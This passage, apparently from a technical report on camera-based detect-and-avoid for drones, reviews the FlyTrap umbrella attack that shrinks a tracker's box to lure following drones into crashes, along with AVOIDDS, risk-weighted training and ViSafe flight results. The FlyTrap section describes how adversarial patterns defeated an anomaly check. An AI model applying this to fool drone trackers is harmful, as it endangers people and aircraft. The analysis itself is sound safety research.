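Xie, Fakih and colleagues, in *FlyTrap* (2026), successfully attacked real drones that follow a chosen person. These drones typically keep their distance by keeping the box around the person the same size in the image. When the attacker opens an umbrella with a computed pattern and points it at the drone, the tracker's box shrinks onto part of the umbrella. The drone then behaves as if the person had moved away and flies closer.

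If the drone starts at distance d₀, the tracked box is r times as wide as the umbrella, and the umbrella is λ times as large as the person, the drone stops at

d = λ × r × d₀.

With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.5, a drone that started 10 m away would stop at 3 m. The camera would capture more of the pattern's detail as the drone approached, so the team computed some patterns on a simulated approach so that the box kept shrinking throughout.

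In tests where the attacker knew the tracker's parameters, those patterns brought the drone within half a metre from every starting distance between 6 and 12 m, while ordinary patterns never did. The drone was not flying freely in these tests. A person carried it forward until the box regained its original size, to measure where it would have stopped.

The researchers then flew three consumer drones whose software they did not know, ten times each. One of several umbrellas worked on all three, and its pattern happened to look like a standing person. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 m away came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never hit the umbrella. The other two drones, which are lighter and follow at about 2 m, crashed into it in six and eight of their ten flights.

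Xie and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the attack by checking that the box behaved as a person's should. One check raised an alarm in 61% of cases for the basic attack, but in only 3% after the team designed the pattern to produce a box of plausible shape. A DAA system that looked only for sudden jumps in a track could similarly miss a gradual error.

FlyTrap works because the umbrella is close. The patterns were effective at up to about 20 m, and perhaps 30 or 40 m with high-resolution video. On the example camera, a 1 m umbrella is about 138 pixels wide at 20 m, and it would have to be 35 m across to look as wide at 700 m. An intruder 20 m away is already deep inside the NMAC limits, too late for a DAA system to prevent an NMAC.

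An error also creates danger differently in the two tasks. A following drone corrects for a bounding box that is too small by flying forward, so its own control system closes the gap. If a DAA system overestimates the distance to an intruder, it waits, and the danger comes from both aircraft continuing on their courses.

### Detection scores and simulated collisions

To measure how often detection errors lead to an NMAC, researchers need to let the detector's output steer an aircraft. *AVOIDDS* does this with camera images rendered by a flight simulator. When a YOLOv8 detector finds the intruder in an image, the software gives the intruder's true position to a controller, which can order a climb or a descent. The simulation therefore tests the effect of missed detections but not of errors in estimated distance.

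The baseline detector flew 8,640 encounters, almost all close to head-on, with each aircraft moving at 60 to 70 m/s. Every one would have ended in an NMAC without avoidance. With the detector in control, 14.3% did:

| Condition | AP | Encounters ending in an NMAC | Share of time with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 85.6 | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| High cirrus | 90.0 | 13.4% | 19.2% |
| Scattered cloud | 88.7 | 14.2% | 19.1% |
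| Broken cloud | 88.8 | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| Overcast | 88.2 | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| Stratus | 78.3 | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 75.0 | 15.7% | 12.4% |
| King Air C90 | 85.2 | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Boeing 737-800 | 98.3 | 14.1% | 28.0% |

Higher AP was associated with fewer NMACs overall, but there were large exceptions. Detection was worst under stratus, where the NMAC rate was average, and the NMAC rate was highest under clear sky. The detector found the Boeing 737 far more reliably than the King Air, but the drone was no safer in encounters with the 737.

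Most of the weather results are too close to tell apart, because each condition has 1,440 encounters and chance alone gives a margin of about one percentage point either way. The 0.9-point gap between the Boeing and the King Air could also be chance. Even so, if AP measured safety well, a 13-point advantage in AP should have produced a visible gain in safety, and it did not.

A second detector also shows that high recall does not guarantee successful avoidance. It was trained only on images taken in good weather around one airport. Its recall on the test images was 92.8%, compared with 90.7% for the baseline, but its AP was lower and 16.5% of its encounters ended in an NMAC.

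AP is a poor guide to collision avoidance partly because it gives every image equal weight. About 63% of the AVOIDDS images show an intruder less than 500 m away, a distance two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds would close in about 4 seconds. The baseline detector found 98% of intruders within 150 m, when about one second remained, and 82% of those beyond 500 m, when there was still time to climb. Better detection in the close images could therefore raise AP without preventing any collisions.

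### Weighting errors by risk

A team that included three of the AVOIDDS researchers had already tried to train a detector on the misses that matter. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, began with a model of how likely their detector was to find an intruder, given its relative height and the time left. They then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to calculate the expected cost of missing the intruder at each earlier point, with a higher cost for a smaller final separation. The weight of a situation is

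w = (risk if the detector misses the intruder) − (risk if it finds it).

Their controller climbs at 8 m/s, and they count an NMAC when two aircraft come within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally. Suppose the intruder is at the same height, and ignore the time the drone needs to start climbing. With 20 seconds left, a one-second delay reduces the final vertical separation from 160 to 152 m, which is still safe. With 3 seconds left, the delay reduces it from 24 to 16 m, and both are too close. With 7 seconds left, the drone clears the intruder by 56 m if it reacts at once but by only 48 m if it waits a second, so a missed detection at that moment causes the NMAC.

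Corso and colleagues used the weights to generate more training images of high-risk situations and to add a term to the training loss that penalised low confidence in those situations. They trained each type of detector three times and compared the results with a baseline in 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would otherwise have ended in an NMAC. The extra images alone reduced NMACs by 33%, the change to the loss alone had only a slight effect, and the two together reduced NMACs by 37%.

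Precision and recall hardly changed, from 78% and 38% for the baseline to 79% and 39% for the detector trained with both methods. Yet the two detectors differed by more than a third in the number of NMACs, which is the clearest evidence that the detector with the best AP is not necessarily the safest.

The method treats each frame separately and assumes the system has no memory, so it does not apply directly to a system with a tracker such as AirTrack's. As in AVOIDDS, the controller received the intruder's true position once the detector had found it. Corso and colleagues also point out that the method does not guarantee safety.

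The weights would be equally useful for testing attacks. A pattern that lowers AP by 30 points at 100 m may do no harm if the drone has already turned, while a five-point drop in the few seconds that decide whether avoidance succeeds may be harmful. Published studies of attacks on detectors do not report these two drops separately.

### ViSafe in flight

ViSafe is the best-documented test of a complete camera-based system in real flight. Its safety controller uses a control barrier function, a formula that is negative while the aircraft are safely apart and rises towards zero as they approach the limit. Kapoor and colleagues use

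h = c + Dⁿ − dⁿ − k × (rate of change of d),

where d is the distance to the intruder, D is the smallest distance allowed, and c, n and k are constants that the team tuned. When the intruder approaches, d is falling, so the last term raises h and makes the controller act sooner against a faster intruder. The controller makes the smallest change to the drone's planned speed and heading that keeps h from rising too quickly.

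The mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if the controller always has the intruder's position. In ViSafe, the controller acts only while the system is tracking an intruder. Before the track begins, the drone flies its planned route, however close the other aircraft is. If the track ended during a turn, the drone would presumably return to that route, which could lead it towards the intruder again. Turning may also make ViSafe more likely to lose the track, because the background sweeps across the image and ViSafe struggles to hold a track when the background changes quickly.

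The team flew two kinds of intruder against a six-rotor drone and counted how often the aircraft came too close:

| Encounter | Closing speed | Violations without ViSafe | Violations with ViSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, six-rotor intruder | 72 km/h | 4 | 2 |
| Overtaking | 18 km/h | 4 | 1 |
| Crossing | 40 km/h | 4 | 1 |
| Head-on, winged intruder | 144 km/h | 2 | 0 |
| Head-on, second site | 72 km/h | 3 | 0 |

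The 144 km/h result is notable for a camera-only system, but it comes from two runs. A system that failed half the time would pass both runs a quarter of the time. The aircraft passed an average of 46 m apart in these runs, compared with 31 m without avoidance. Both distances are well under 500 ft (152 m), so the lack of violations is relative to a smaller limit that the team set for its tests.

ViSafe did worse in simulation, where it came too close to the other aircraft in 6,071 of 12,000 encounters with varied weather and lighting. It failed in 91% of encounters below the horizon and 10% of those above. In the real flights, there were violations in four of six encounters below the horizon and none of six above. AirTrack's recall differs much less, at 36% below the horizon and 59% above with its classifier on. A moderate loss of recall can become an almost total loss of protection if it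 stops the tracker from establishing a steady track in time.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the simulation is conservative, since the real flights went better. The real and simulated flights are hard to compare, because there were only a few dozen real flights and they did not cover the same range of weather.

### A missed aircraft, a false alert and a car that can stop

Corso and colleagues treat false detections as reducing efficiency without affecting the risk of collision. That is reasonable in a simulation with only two aircraft and no obstacles. A real drone that swerves in response to a false detection could turn towards an aircraft it has not seen, or descend towards a building. Unnecessary manoeuvres also drain the battery, and an operator who sees too many false alerts may turn down the system's sensitivity.

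Trackers limit false alerts by waiting for confirmation. At ten frames a second and AirTrack's rate of 0.0018 false detections per image, two in a row would occur about once every 8.6 hours of flight if they were independent. A cloud edge or a mark on the lens persists from frame to frame, so the true rate would be higher. Each extra frame of confirmation also delays the alert in a real encounter, which uses up about 9 m at 180 knots.

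How likely an intruder must be before the drone turns should depend on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing an aircraft were 1,000 times as harmful as turning needlessly, the drone should turn whenever the chance of a real intruder was above about 0.1%. In practice, a drone with that threshold would turn constantly, so designers set it higher. Lowering the threshold makes it easier for an attacker to create a false aircraft but harder to hide a real one.

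Cars face the same choice but have a better fallback. A car that is unsure what is ahead can brake, and at 30 mph it stops in about 15 m. Jia and colleagues note that a false detection of a car cutting in could cause an emergency stop and a collision from behind. But stopping removes the car's own contribution to the closing speed, and most of what it might hit is stationary too.

A drone with rotors can also stop, but the intruder keeps coming. If a 60-knot drone could halt instantly when a light aircraft flying toward it at 120 knots was 700 m away, the time to collision would rise from 7.6 to 11.3 seconds, and the drone would still have to move out of the way. A drone that depends on wings for lift cannot stop at all, and Kapoor and colleagues note that some aircraft would crash if they tried to loiter.
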